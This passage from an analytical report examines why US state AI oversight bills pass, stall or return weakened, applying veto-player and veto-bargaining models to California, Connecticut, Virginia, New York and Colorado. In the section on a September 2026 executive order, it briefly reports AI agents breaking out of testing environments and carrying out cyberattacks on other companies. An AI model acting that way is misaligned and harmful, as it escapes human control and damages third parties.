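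- Bills that committees approve go on the floor calendar in the order in which they arrive.
- Party caucuses may not bind their members to vote a certain way.

*Party Power or Preferences?* (Cox, Kousser and McCubbins 2010) treats the GAVEL amendment as a quasi-experiment because it took away leaders' powers while legislators' preferences stayed the same. If preferences alone decided what passed, the results should not have changed. But after the amendment, the Republican majority was rolled more often and policy moved further left.

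The same study includes a second comparison, from California's Assembly, where the majority party's control of the agenda also varied. In both states, leaders used their control to screen out bills that would have split their party and gave more floor time to bills that set the two parties against each other.

The effects on rolls were modest. Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, an archived summary by a graduate student, notes that the minority did badly even where the majority could not control the agenda. Its author concludes that informal persuasion must matter more than formal rules. That conclusion is too strong, because a party with more seats will win most votes without persuading anyone. Wikisum's notes on a 2005 version of the study also call the evidence on rolls very weak. However, they describe a much larger change in the direction of policy, with "far more" left-leaning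 bills passing in Colorado when leaders lacked control.

Shor and Kistner put rolls at an average of 1.2 percent of floor votes in the states from 2011 to 2023, so even a large relative change is small in absolute terms. GAVEL also changed three rules at once, so nobody can separate the effect of guaranteed hearings from the effects of the calendar change and the limits on caucuses.

Leaders still chose which committee received a bill, and they adapted by creating what were known as "kill committees", filled with members from safe districts who would reliably vote the party line. Opponents of GAVEL had warned in 1988 that any majority would find a way around it. But the amendment did make a lasting difference, because somebody now has to vote against a bill to kill it in committee.

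### Why the rules aren't enough

Shor and Kistner found large differences between parties working under the same rules. Republican majorities were rolled on 1.6 percent of floor votes, compared with 0.4 percent for Democratic ones. In New Hampshire's House, the rate fell from 4.5 percent under Republicans to 0.9 percent when Democrats took over for 2013–14, then rose to 20 percent after Republicans won the chamber back. In Colorado, where GAVEL binds both parties, Republican majorities were rolled more than ten times as often as Democratic ones.

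Internal division explains some of the gap, since Republican majorities with a wider range of views had more rolls, though this was not true of Democrats. A forecast based only on California's rules would therefore miss important features of the party using them.

Written rules can also be misleading. The Speaker of the California Assembly can refuse to bring a bill up, as reportedly happened to AB 1777, the bill on truck and train emissions. Yet Shor and Kistner describe the Assembly as a chamber that votes on bills in the order they leave committee.

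Roll rates are also of limited use in California. In an 80-member house with 60 Democrats and 20 Republicans, a roll would require at least 21 Democrats to join every Republican while at least 31 other Democrats voted no. That would be unusual even if leaders had no control over the agenda. Roll rates also miss cases where a committee holds a bill that most Democrats support. The research on rolls shows that rules let leaders block bills their party dislikes, but it doesn't explain why a committee would hold a bill like SB 833, which nobody had voted against.

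### Six predictions for AI oversight bills

The first three predictions depend on assumptions about what chairs and governors dislike, while the last three follow more directly from the idea of a win set.

1. **Narrow bills do better than broad ones.** Each extra duty gives a gatekeeper another reason to object, and a bill on several subjects may have to go through more committees. But a broad bill can also include something for each skeptic, so this is a tendency and not a rule. If broad bills survived as often as narrow ones on the same subject, the prediction would be wrong.

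2. **Disclosure does better than licensing or liability.** A company that must publish a safety policy can otherwise carry on much as before. If it needs a license, the state can stop it from operating, and liability exposes it to costs that are hard to predict. Disclosure bills are therefore closer to existing law and more likely to fall inside the win set. The prediction fails if licensing and liability bills become law about as often, with those duties intact.

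3. **Bills that cost the state little do better.** A cheap bill can avoid the suspense file. Comparing bills that are about equally strict would be the fairest test. Studies and task forces need separate treatment, because they ask almost nothing of companies, so strictness can't explain their poor record on the Assembly's file.

4. **Each added gatekeeper favors the status quo.** If a bill faced four gatekeepers who decided independently, each as selective as the suspense hearings of 2026, its chance of surviving all four would be only about 28 percent. By the absorption rule, though, a gatekeeper who objects only to bills that others would have stopped anyway makes no difference. What should matter is how many gatekeepers are more skeptical than the rest.

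5. **Bills come back weaker.** A chair who won't accept 6 may accept 3.9, so an author can save the bill by cutting it, either in committee or in a new version the next year. Some of this weakening is probably for show, since an author who expects to lose provisions can add a few to give away. If failed bills usually returned as strict as before and then passed, and nobody's position had changed, the prediction would be wrong.

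6. **Enacted laws are hard to repeal.** Suppose the bill at 3.9 becomes law, so that 3.9 is the new status quo. The chair at 2 would like to weaken it, but the governor at 4 would veto almost any cut. The floor majority would like to strengthen it, but the chair would hold that bill. The win set is now empty, and the law stays where it is until someone's views change or someone new takes over.

The sixth prediction implies that the veto points that protect a weak law from repeal also make it hard to improve, so a compromise that supporters of regulation regard as a first step could last for years. The state's veto points do not protect a law from preemption, in which a higher level of government's law displaces it, because Congress can preempt a state law without the approval of the chair or the governor.

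Existing research supports the fourth prediction only in part. *Stalemate in the States* fits it. But Brown and Garlick (2023) found that the ideological distance between a state's two chambers had only a modest effect on how often the second chamber passed bills the first had approved. That rate was much more closely related to how professional the legislature was, and especially to the length of its session. Time and staff may matter as much as disagreement, which is a problem for any model based only on what the players want.

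All six predictions are also hard to test fairly because legislators write their bills with the expected obstacles in mind. A legislator who faces a hostile chair may write a narrow, inexpensive bill, while one with a friendly chair may write a more ambitious one. Narrow bills would then face hostile chairs more often, so narrowing a bill would appear to help its chances less than it does.

### Objections to the theory

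**Preferences are hard to measure.** The example works because everyone's ideal is known. In California, Democrats almost never vote no and held bills get no vote, so a forecaster can learn very little from roll calls about what a chair wants. Shor and Kistner have a related problem with the content of bills, and use the sponsors' ideology as a rough substitute. Forecasters can partly solve the problem by ranking preferences. They don't need to know that the chair is at 2 if past holds, demands for amendments and public statements all suggest that the chair is more skeptical than the governor.

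**Crises change what people want.** A serious AI accident might move the chair from 2 to 5 overnight. The win set would then extend to 8, beyond which the governor would block a bill, so the bill at 6 could pass. The theory can't predict accidents, so its forecasts depend on conditions staying roughly as they are. But it does help show whose change of mind would matter. If the accident moved only the governor, the chair would still block the bill at 6.

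**More stages also give supporters more chances to advance a bill.** They can start in the friendlier house, put the text into another bill, or try again next year. A veto player from the other party can even force an issue onto the agenda. Shor and Kistner found that when a Republican governor faced a Democratic majority, the rate of rolls was about 0.2 percentage points higher, a large increase on an average of 0.4 percent. These chances can get a bill considered, but everyone whose agreement is necessary still has to accept it. Extra stages therefore help supporters most when they offer a way around a hostile gatekeeper instead of only adding another approval.

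**The theory can explain any outcome after the fact.** An analyst can usually find a veto player who disliked a bill that died, and can say that the opponents of a bill that passed weren't really veto players. Ganghof gives the example of pension reform in Britain, which fit the theory only after a scholar counted the executive as several players. Analysts can avoid this problem by naming the veto players and ranking their positions before the decision, then counting the theory's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

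Correct forecasts would not prove much if they were too easy to make. Even a lobbyist who did not know the theory would expect low-cost, narrow bills to do well. The theory's more surprising claims would be a better test, and California's change of governor in January 2027 offers a chance to test one. If the appropriations chairs are the main obstacle to strict AI bills, the bills that reach the new governor's desk should look much the same as before. If the kinds of bills that the committees hold change quickly while the chairs stay the same, the governor's office was probably behind many of the earlier holds.

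## Which AI oversight bills survived in California, and in what form?

Governor Newsom vetoed three of the best-known AI bills of 2024 and 2025, but each led to a law within about a year. SB 53 followed SB 1047 on frontier models, SB 947 followed SB 7 on AI in the workplace, and SB 1119 followed AB 1064 on chatbots for children. The laws left out some of the strictest duties in the vetoed bills. A fourth effort, on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care, failed in the legislature in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and does not seem to have produced a law.

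| Bill | Strongest provision | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Outside audits and a shutdown switch for the largest models | Vetoed, 2024 |
| SB 53 | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Signed, 2025 |
| AB 331 | Bias assessments, with a right to sue | Held in committee, 2023 |
| AB 2930 | Bias assessments, in the end only for employment | No Senate floor vote, 2024 |
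| AB 1018 | A right to appeal important automated decisions | Postponed on the Senate floor, 2025 |
| SB 7 | A ban on firing or disciplining workers by software alone | Vetoed, 2025 |
| SB 947 | The same ban, with fewer notices | Signed, 2026 |
| SB 243 | Suicide-prevention protocols, with a right to sue | Signed, 2025 |
| AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for children if certain harms are foreseeable | Vetoed, 2025 |
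| SB 1119 | Child-safety audits and time limits for chatbots | Signed, 2026 |
| SB 867 | A ban on toys that contain companion chatbots | Reached the governor, 2026 |
| SB 813 | State standards for organizations that check AI systems | Signed, 2026 |
| AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors | Signed, 2026 |

### Frontier safety: SB 1047 and SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" to shut a model down. It would also have made them more clearly liable for harm, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), which reprints a CalMatters story.

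The bill came off the Assembly's suspense file in August 2024 with substantial amendments. They dropped a planned state division for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges over false safety statements. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have covered, had asked for several of these changes. The audits and the kill switch survived, and both houses passed the bill.

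Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He wrote that it could restrict large companies and risk "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", although he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety protocols, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protect employees who report serious risks. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, call it a "pared down version" of SB 1047 without several of the testing and safety requirements. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire anyone to check whether their protocols are any good.

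### The September 2026 order

On September 18, 2026, Newsom returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law, including whether the state should:

- make large frontier developers host independent verifiers in their labs for periodic audits
- require independent checks of the safety plans and risk assessments that companies already have to file
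- require a kill switch for frontier models and have outsiders verify that it works
- widen incident reporting to cover loss of control over an AI system.

Lost Coast Outpost links the change to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and carried out cyberattacks on other companies. Anthropic's chief executive had also called for a slowdown in AI development, which other industry leaders endorsed.

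The order imposes no duties on AI companies, although some headlines described it as new safety rules. A governor can direct state agencies without the legislature's agreement, which avoids every veto point in both houses. Only a statute can require a private company to install a kill switch, so that proposal still has to get through all of those veto points.

LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that the administration published its recommendations on November 18 and that Newsom promoted the kill switch. The recommendations also include standby authority to cap the use of AI to build more advanced AI. The AI Special Session campaign objects in *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety* that the state would not use this power right away, and wants legislators to impose the cap now.

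By December 1, four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom planned another order so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. He preferred a special session, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised to put "independent verification" and "real shutdown authority" into law, so the most contested parts of SB 1047 could return in 2027 under a governor who has already endorsed them.

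### Automated decisions: three quiet failures and a veto

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 331 would have required companies to assess automated decision systems for bias before using them for important decisions about people, and would have let individuals sue. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2023.

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2024 with AB 2930. It passed the Assembly, but Senate amendments narrowed it to employment, and the session ended without a Senate floor vote. In 2025 she introduced AB 1018, which again reached beyond employment and included a right to appeal. It also passed the Assembly and cleared the Senate's suspense file, but it stalled on the Senate floor and became a two-year bill.

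AB 1018 is not in Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), a law firm's selection of the main bills that passed in 2026. A bill that affected so many businesses would almost certainly have been included if it had passed. None of the three bills seems to have lost a vote.

SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covered only the workplace and got further. It would have barred employers from using software as the sole basis for firing or disciplining a worker. It would also have required them to tell workers and job applicants about their automated systems in advance, keep a list of them, and explain decisions afterward. SB 7 seems to have been the workplace bill that lost its appeals process on the August 2025 suspense file.

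Labor unions generally supported SB 7, while chambers of commerce said it would burden small businesses (Mithani, 2025, *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*). In his veto message, Newsom called the notice requirements "unfocused" and objected to "overly broad restrictions". He also wanted legislators to see how well the state privacy agency's new regulations on automated decisions worked before passing a law on the subject.

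SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, keeps the core of SB 7. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker afterward. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, found no other US state with a ban on sole reliance.

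The advance notice and the list of systems seem to be gone. Job applicants lost the most, because the new ban covers discipline and termination but not hiring, so a company could reject applicants by software alone without violating it.

### Chatbots: a weak law, then a stronger one

In 2025 the legislature sent Newsom two bills on companion chatbots, which are designed to simulate a relationship with the user. One of them, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human. People can sue over violations.

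Mithani reports that legislators weakened SB 243 before passing it, and that Newsom's office weighed in on the deliberations. The child-safety groups Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction withdrew their support for the bill and backed AB 1064 instead.

AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children if the products were "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Technology lobbies paid for a social media campaign against it. Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, writing that its restrictions were so broad they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products.

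SB 1119, signed on September 10, 2026, regulates children's use of AI chatbots but does not ban it. Its requirements include risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). By default, a child may use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators must alert parents to a threat of self-harm and could be liable if they fail to act.

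It also closes a gap in SB 243, whose rules for minors apply only when an operator knows that a user is one. Operators now have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

SB 1119 drops AB 1064's requirement that an operator show a product is unlikely to cause certain harms before offering it to a child. That makes it weaker in an important respect, but it also requires operators to pay for audits and build controls that AB 1064, at least in Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's summary, did not require.

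OpenAI supported SB 1119 after negotiating over it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) treats this support as a change in the company's approach to state regulation. Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, and Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243, were among the new law's authors, so the two sides of the 2025 contest now supported the same bill.

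The outcomes of three other chatbot bills are less clear. SB 867, on toys, passed the legislature, but whether it became law is uncertain, so the comparisons of signed and vetoed bills below leave it out. SB 300 and AB 2023 are not in Wiley's selection, which is weak evidence that they failed because the selection is incomplete.

### Outside checks that companies can decline

Governor Newsom signed two bills on independent AI oversight in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026).

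Neither law requires an AI company to hire one of these organizations or auditors. On this point, both are much weaker than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have required audits of the largest developers.

The voluntary framework still has some value because, if the state later makes audits mandatory, the new standards could prevent developers from choosing friendly auditors with no relevant expertise. Newsom's September order sped up the preparations. The Government Operations Agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish the application process for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027 for what appears to be the first stage of the auditor registry.

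SB 1119 requires outside audits, but only for children's safety on companion chatbots. The most capable AI models could therefore face fewer mandatory checks than these chatbots.

### How a veto threat works before any veto

A governor can weaken a bill without vetoing it. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) explains how this works with US presidents. Members of Congress don't know exactly which bills the president will sign, so they guess from threats and earlier vetoes and write their bills accordingly.

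On the same scale as before, existing law is at 0 and the legislative majority's ideal is at 6. Suppose legislators can't tell whether the governor's ideal is 4 or 2. A governor at 4 would sign a bill at 6, while a governor at 2 would veto it but sign one at 3.9.

The majority can play safe with 3.9, which leaves it 2.1 steps from its ideal. Or it can gamble on 6, which costs it nothing if the governor is at 4 and six steps if the governor is at 2. If *p* is the chance that the governor is at 4, the gamble is worthwhile when:

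6 × (1 − *p*) < 2.1, or *p* > 0.65

A veto threat works if it persuades legislators that *p* is below 65 percent. They then send the bill at 3.9 and the governor signs it, so counting vetoes misses the governor's influence.

Threats are easy to make, though, and a governor at 4 also has a reason to make one, since 3.9 is much closer to 4 than 6 is. Legislators who know this will discount the threat. An actual veto is more convincing because it would leave a governor at 4 worse off. Existing law would stay in place for another year, four steps from the governor's ideal, whereas signing the bill would have put the law only two steps away.

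Even so, the governor could gain from the veto. If legislators return a year later with a bill at 3.9, the governor at 4 gains 1.9 steps for each year the new law lasts and makes up the loss in just over a year. A veto is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the governor is hard to please. Either way, the model predicts a weaker next version.

SB 243 seems to have come from this sort of bargaining, since Newsom's office took part and the legislature then passed a weaker bill. But nobody has shown that the office threatened a veto or asked for the specific cuts.

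SB 243 may also have hurt AB 1064's chances. Suppose a governor's ideal law is at 4 on a scale of strictness, and he signs any bill that is at least as close to 4 as existing law is. If existing law is at 0, he would accept a bill as strict as 8. If a weaker bill has already moved the law to 2, he would accept nothing above 6, so he would veto a bill at 7 that he would otherwise have signed. Newsom's veto message on AB 1064 fits this, because he pointed to SB 243 as the better way to address the harms chatbots pose to children.

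Cameron's model also implies that a governor in his last year has less reason to veto an acceptable bill in the hope of a better one. Newsom could not expect to be in office for the next version of any bill he vetoed in September 2026. His veto rate did fall, from nearly 16 percent in 2024 to about 10 percent in 2026, but the balanced budget and his likely presidential campaign could also explain the drop.

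The model may not fit Sacramento well, because Cameron was most interested in periods when different parties held the presidency and Congress, whereas Newsom was bargaining with his own party. Democrats can settle disagreements privately and have reasons to spare each other embarrassment, so outsiders will see fewer of the veto threats.

Newsom's veto messages were not a reliable guide to what he would sign. He criticized SB 1047 for singling out the largest and most expensive models, but SB 53 also applies to the largest models. When he vetoed SB 7, he asked legislators to see how the privacy agency's regulations worked before trying again. He then signed SB 947 three months before businesses had to comply with the main rules on automated decisions, in January 2027. Either his position changed or his stated objections were not the decisive ones.

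### Did AI bills really die out of sight?

SB 1047, the best-known AI safety bill in the country, survived the suspense file and passed both houses before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and published his reasons. It is the strongest counterexample to the view that AI regulation mostly dies in secret.

The case is even harder to make for the 2026 session, when at least 21 AI bills reached Newsom and nine AI measures are known to have been held at the main suspense hearings (three by the Assembly committee in May and six in August). The 21 include 18 of the 19 passed bills that Wiley lists under "Key AI Legislation", leaving out AB 2, which is mainly about social media. Newsom also signed at least three AI bills that are not on Wiley's list. One requires AI training at public colleges, one requires public comments at local meetings to come from real people, and one deals with AI-generated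 sexual material involving children.

In the 2025 session, 30 of the 47 AI-related bills that MultiState counted had stalled by the end of August. Newsom later vetoed six major technology bills, about three of which were mainly about AI. Five to ten AI bills therefore stalled in the legislature for each one he vetoed, depending on how many of the six count as AI bills. Some of the 30 were only postponed, so this ratio overstates how many died there.

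Many more bills therefore stalled quietly than were vetoed, though the most famous bills were not among them. Bills become famous partly because they survive longer. SB 1047 had been through months of hearings, lobbying and press coverage by the time Newsom vetoed it, while AB 331 stopped in its first house, before most people outside Sacramento had a reason to hear of it.

All three vetoed bills had successors that became law at the next attempt, while AB 331 and AB 2930 led only to further stalled bills. One likely reason is that a vetoed bill has already passed both houses, so its author only has to satisfy the governor, whereas a held bill's author may not know whom to satisfy. Three cases on each side are too few to prove that vetoes are easier to recover from, and the bills on automated decisions also affected more industries than the others.

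### Labor, public alarm or weaker bills?

Unions had more influence in 2026 than in 2025, but their support was not enough by itself. Newsom vetoed SB 7 even though they supported it. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), an early version of the CalMatters story on the unions' slate, traces their February 2026 warning about a presidential run to that veto. The warning could well have helped SB 947, but Newsom signed only some of the bills on the slate. Labor's campaign also can't explain SB 53, which he signed months before the campaign began.

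Public alarm explains the September 2026 order better than it explains the laws that came just before it. The legislature had passed SB 813 and AB 1405 by August 31. In September, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill all humans" resigned, and industry leaders supported a slowdown. These events could have affected Newsom's decision to sign the bills but not the legislature's votes, though news of earlier incidents may have reached legislators in time.

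Concern about children clearly helped SB 1119, which is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. But that concern was probably not enough by itself, since legislators and Newsom already knew about such deaths when he vetoed AB 1064 that October.

Of the three explanations, only the bills' **weaker provisions** apply at least partly to every case. SB 53 had no compulsory audits or kill switch, and SB 947 required fewer notices. SB 1119 let children keep using chatbots, and companies do not have to use the auditors that SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate. Weaker provisions also reduced opposition, most visibly when OpenAI supported SB 1119.

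SB 1119 is an imperfect fit, however. It added many duties to existing law, and under a simple model, a governor who had vetoed one strict chatbot bill would be expected to resist another. Most plausibly, lawmakers removed the provision most likely to cause a veto, and growing concern then made the rest easier to accept. Pressure from labor probably did the same for SB 947.

Separating the effect of labor's new pressure from that of the weaker provisions would require sending Newsom SB 7 again in 2026, word for word, with that pressure behind it. That experiment is impossible to run, so the relative importance of the two causes is a matter of judgment.

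### How the six predictions did

1. **Narrow bills do better than broad ones: borne out, with exceptions.** SB 947 covered less than SB 7 and became law, while AB 1018, the broadest of the bills on automated decisions, stalled. But AB 2930 also failed after legislators had narrowed it to employment, and SB 1119 passed with a long list of duties.

2. **Disclosure does better than licensing or liability: borne out weakly for liability, untested for licensing.** SB 53 replaced SB 1047's audits and liability with transparency. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's 2025 roundup allows a rough wider test. Newsom signed five of the six AI and online-platform bills that were mainly about disclosure or warnings, and three of the six that made it easier to sue. The exceptions matter, though. AB 93 only asked data centers to disclose their water use, and he vetoed it. SB 243 let people sue, and he signed it.

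3. **Bills that cost the state little do better: untested.** Nobody has compared cost estimates for equally strict versions of these bills. SB 1047 did lose its proposed state division on the suspense file, which probably made it cheaper, but Newsom's objections to SB 1047, SB 7 and AB 1064 were mainly about innovation and breadth. SB 813 and AB 1405 both gave a state agency new work and passed.

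4. **Each added gatekeeper favors the status quo: untested.** All these bills faced roughly the same stages, so California alone can't show what an extra one does. Their last obstacles did vary. The governor stopped three bills, two others stalled on the Senate floor, and an appropriations committee held one.

5. **Bills come back weaker: borne out.** SB 53 and SB 947 are clear examples, and SB 1119 is a partial one. AB 1018 went the other way, returning broader than the final version of AB 2930, and it did not pass in 2025. SB 1047 shows the limits of giving ground, because Wiener accepted major amendments on the suspense file and still got a veto. He had to give up more the following year.

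6. **Enacted laws are hard to repeal: untested.** California hasn't repealed any of the AI laws in these families, but they are too new for that to mean much. The closest case is the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, an older law on children's online services, which the legislature voted in 2026 to repeal and replace with different duties.

The sixth prediction also implied that a weak first law would be hard to strengthen, but California's chatbot legislation contradicts that. Newsom signed SB 1119 less than a year after SB 243. Legislators have also kept changing the California AI Transparency Act, which requires tools for identifying AI-generated images, video and audio. In 2025 they delayed it by seven months and extended it to recording devices and online platforms, and in 2026 they passed two more bills to revise it.

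The model predicted a standstill because it treated everyone's views as fixed. Views on chatbots changed, and one of the largest companies affected had decided to support a stricter law.

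## Where do AI bills die in other legislatures?

Most AI bills in other legislatures die in committee without losing a vote, as they do in California. The best-known bills usually get further. In Connecticut, Virginia and New York, the governor was the main obstacle. Colorado passed a broad AI law, then delayed and replaced it. Congress has passed neither a broad AI law nor a ban on state AI laws. In Canada, the European Union and Britain, the executive can end a bill, or decline to introduce one, without a vote.

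### How many state AI bills become law?

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, and 144 of them (12 percent) became law, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In 2024 they introduced 634, and 99 (16 percent) became law. The number of new laws rose by almost half from 2024 to 2025, but a smaller share of bills became law.

Other organizations get very different rates because they count different bills. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) used a database from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted only bills that could affect private companies. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives totals from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts enacted laws.

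| Count for 2025 | Bills | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Consumer Federation of America (to August) | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | At most 18 | 9% |
| Brennen | — | 159 | — |

Gluck and colleagues list 20 bills as enacted, but nine were still awaiting a governor's decision. Newsom later vetoed at least two of them, SB 7 and AB 1064.

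Few of the new laws regulate AI companies. Of the 144 that MultiState counted, 67 deal with deepfakes, 27 contain no mandates and 22 apply only to government. The other 28 place specific duties on private developers or users of AI, and most of these laws are narrow.

Figures for 2026 cover only part of the year. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date a year earlier. The final total will be higher, partly because California's bills reached Newsom later. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described states in June as increasingly regulating AI, which was true of the bills they introduced but not of the number of laws they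 passed.

### What happens to the rest?

Nobody seems to have sorted AI bills nationwide by stage as precisely as CalMatters sorts California's. The closest attempt, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, covers 1,419 bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. It found that most never reached a floor vote, and that the main barrier was referral to a specialist committee. Once a bill got past that stage, support from both parties mattered most.

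Very few AI bills formally fail. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) checked the status of 386 bills in late October 2025, when most legislatures had finished for the year. Of 114 bills on government structures and similar subjects, 44 had passed and 64 were still "active", leaving six that had failed. Among bills on transparency and trust, 80 percent were active and fewer than 5 percent had failed.

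Some of the bills counted as active had already died. New Jersey and Virginia began new two-year sessions in 2026, and Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet only every other year, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so unfinished bills in those six states died when the old session ended. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of bills on labeling AI-generated content, found that most of the unsuccessful ones also lapsed at the end of a session.

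A bill can stall in committee without losing a vote, as North Carolina's House Bill 934 did. The Regulatory Reform Committee approved it on April 29, 2025, and a judiciary committee approved a revised version a week later. The bill then went to a third committee, on election law, and was still there when *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examined the state's AI policy.

### Connecticut: a veto threat stops the second chamber

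Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state Senate in 2025, but the House never took it up because Governor Ned Lamont had threatened a veto. The bill, from state senator James Maroney, would have required companies to assess the impact of AI systems that make important decisions about people and to let consumers appeal. CT Mirror (2025) reported that Lamont feared damage to the state's technology sector, and that this was the second year in a row that legislators had decided not to regulate AI in business.

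Lamont and the leaders of both chambers are Democrats. House leaders had little reason to spend the last days of a session on a bill that their own governor would veto, and shelving it spared their members an awkward vote. The record shows only that the House did not call the bill. But because Lamont threatened the veto publicly, outsiders know much more about why SB 2 died than about why a California committee held SB 833.

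Some of its content became law through other bills that year. Maroney's SB 1295, a privacy bill, requires companies to assess the impact of certain automated decisions and gives consumers some rights over them. The state budget, a must-pass bill, included $500,000 for an online AI academy.

In 2026 Governor Ned Lamont helped write the next bill, SB 5. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) describes it as a joint effort by Lamont, Maroney and the attorney general. It passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17, according to *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (International Business Times UK). Its provisions began taking effect on October 1, 2026.

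SB 5 covers more subjects than SB 2 did, including chatbots for children, but it requires less of companies that use AI to make decisions. Its employment rules require disclosure but not risk assessments or internal governance programs, and Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that the bill does not address "algorithmic discrimination." It also protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, but doesn't require those companies to assess risks or report incidents.

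### Virginia: a veto without a successor

Virginia's HB 2094, which was similar to SB 2, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems and explain decisions that went against a consumer. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. Youngkin argued that existing laws dealt with discrimination and that the bill would discourage investment. Democrats held only 51 of 100 seats in the House and 21 of 40 in the Senate, far short of the two-thirds needed for an override.

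Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, became governor of Virginia in January 2026, and Democrats kept both chambers. If Youngkin had been the only obstacle, a new version of HB 2094 should have had a good chance of becoming law, but none seems to have done so. The Virginia measure listed in a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), HB 797, concerns independent organizations that verify AI systems, and its title suggests that it gives a legislative commission a task.

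Other states were also abandoning broad bills on algorithmic discrimination, so Virginia's legislators may have lost interest. Members can also vote for a bill knowing that a hostile governor will keep it from becoming law, so its passage can overstate its support. A vetoed bill does not always return as law, though California's best-known ones did.

### New York: rewritten after it passed

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill set safety rules for developers of frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes.

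New York's governors customarily negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, since they cannot rewrite it on their own. The legislature often waits months before formally sending a bill to the governor, which leaves time to bargain. The governor and legislative leaders agree on "chapter amendments", the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the amendments early in the next session. The original is already law by then, so the governor has to trust legislators to pass the amendments.

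The RAISE Act lost some of its strongest provisions this way. The version that passed in June would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version dropped that ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It still required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which made it close to California's SB 53.

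Lawyers trusted the agreement enough to treat it as law before the vote. In early 2026, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) already showed the act with its amendments, which it described as "widely expected" to pass. The amendments passed, and the law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Anyone can compare the two texts of the RAISE Act and see what changed, but finding out who asked for each change is much harder. A count of bills would miss these changes because it would list the act only as passed and signed.

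### Colorado: a law that never took effect

In 2024 Colorado passed the country's first broad AI law, SB 24-205. The state's GAVEL amendment guarantees every bill a committee vote, but broad AI bills also got through one or both chambers in states without such a rule, so the amendment may not be why SB 24-205 passed.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation. The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session, and later that year they agreed only to postpone it to June 30, 2026.

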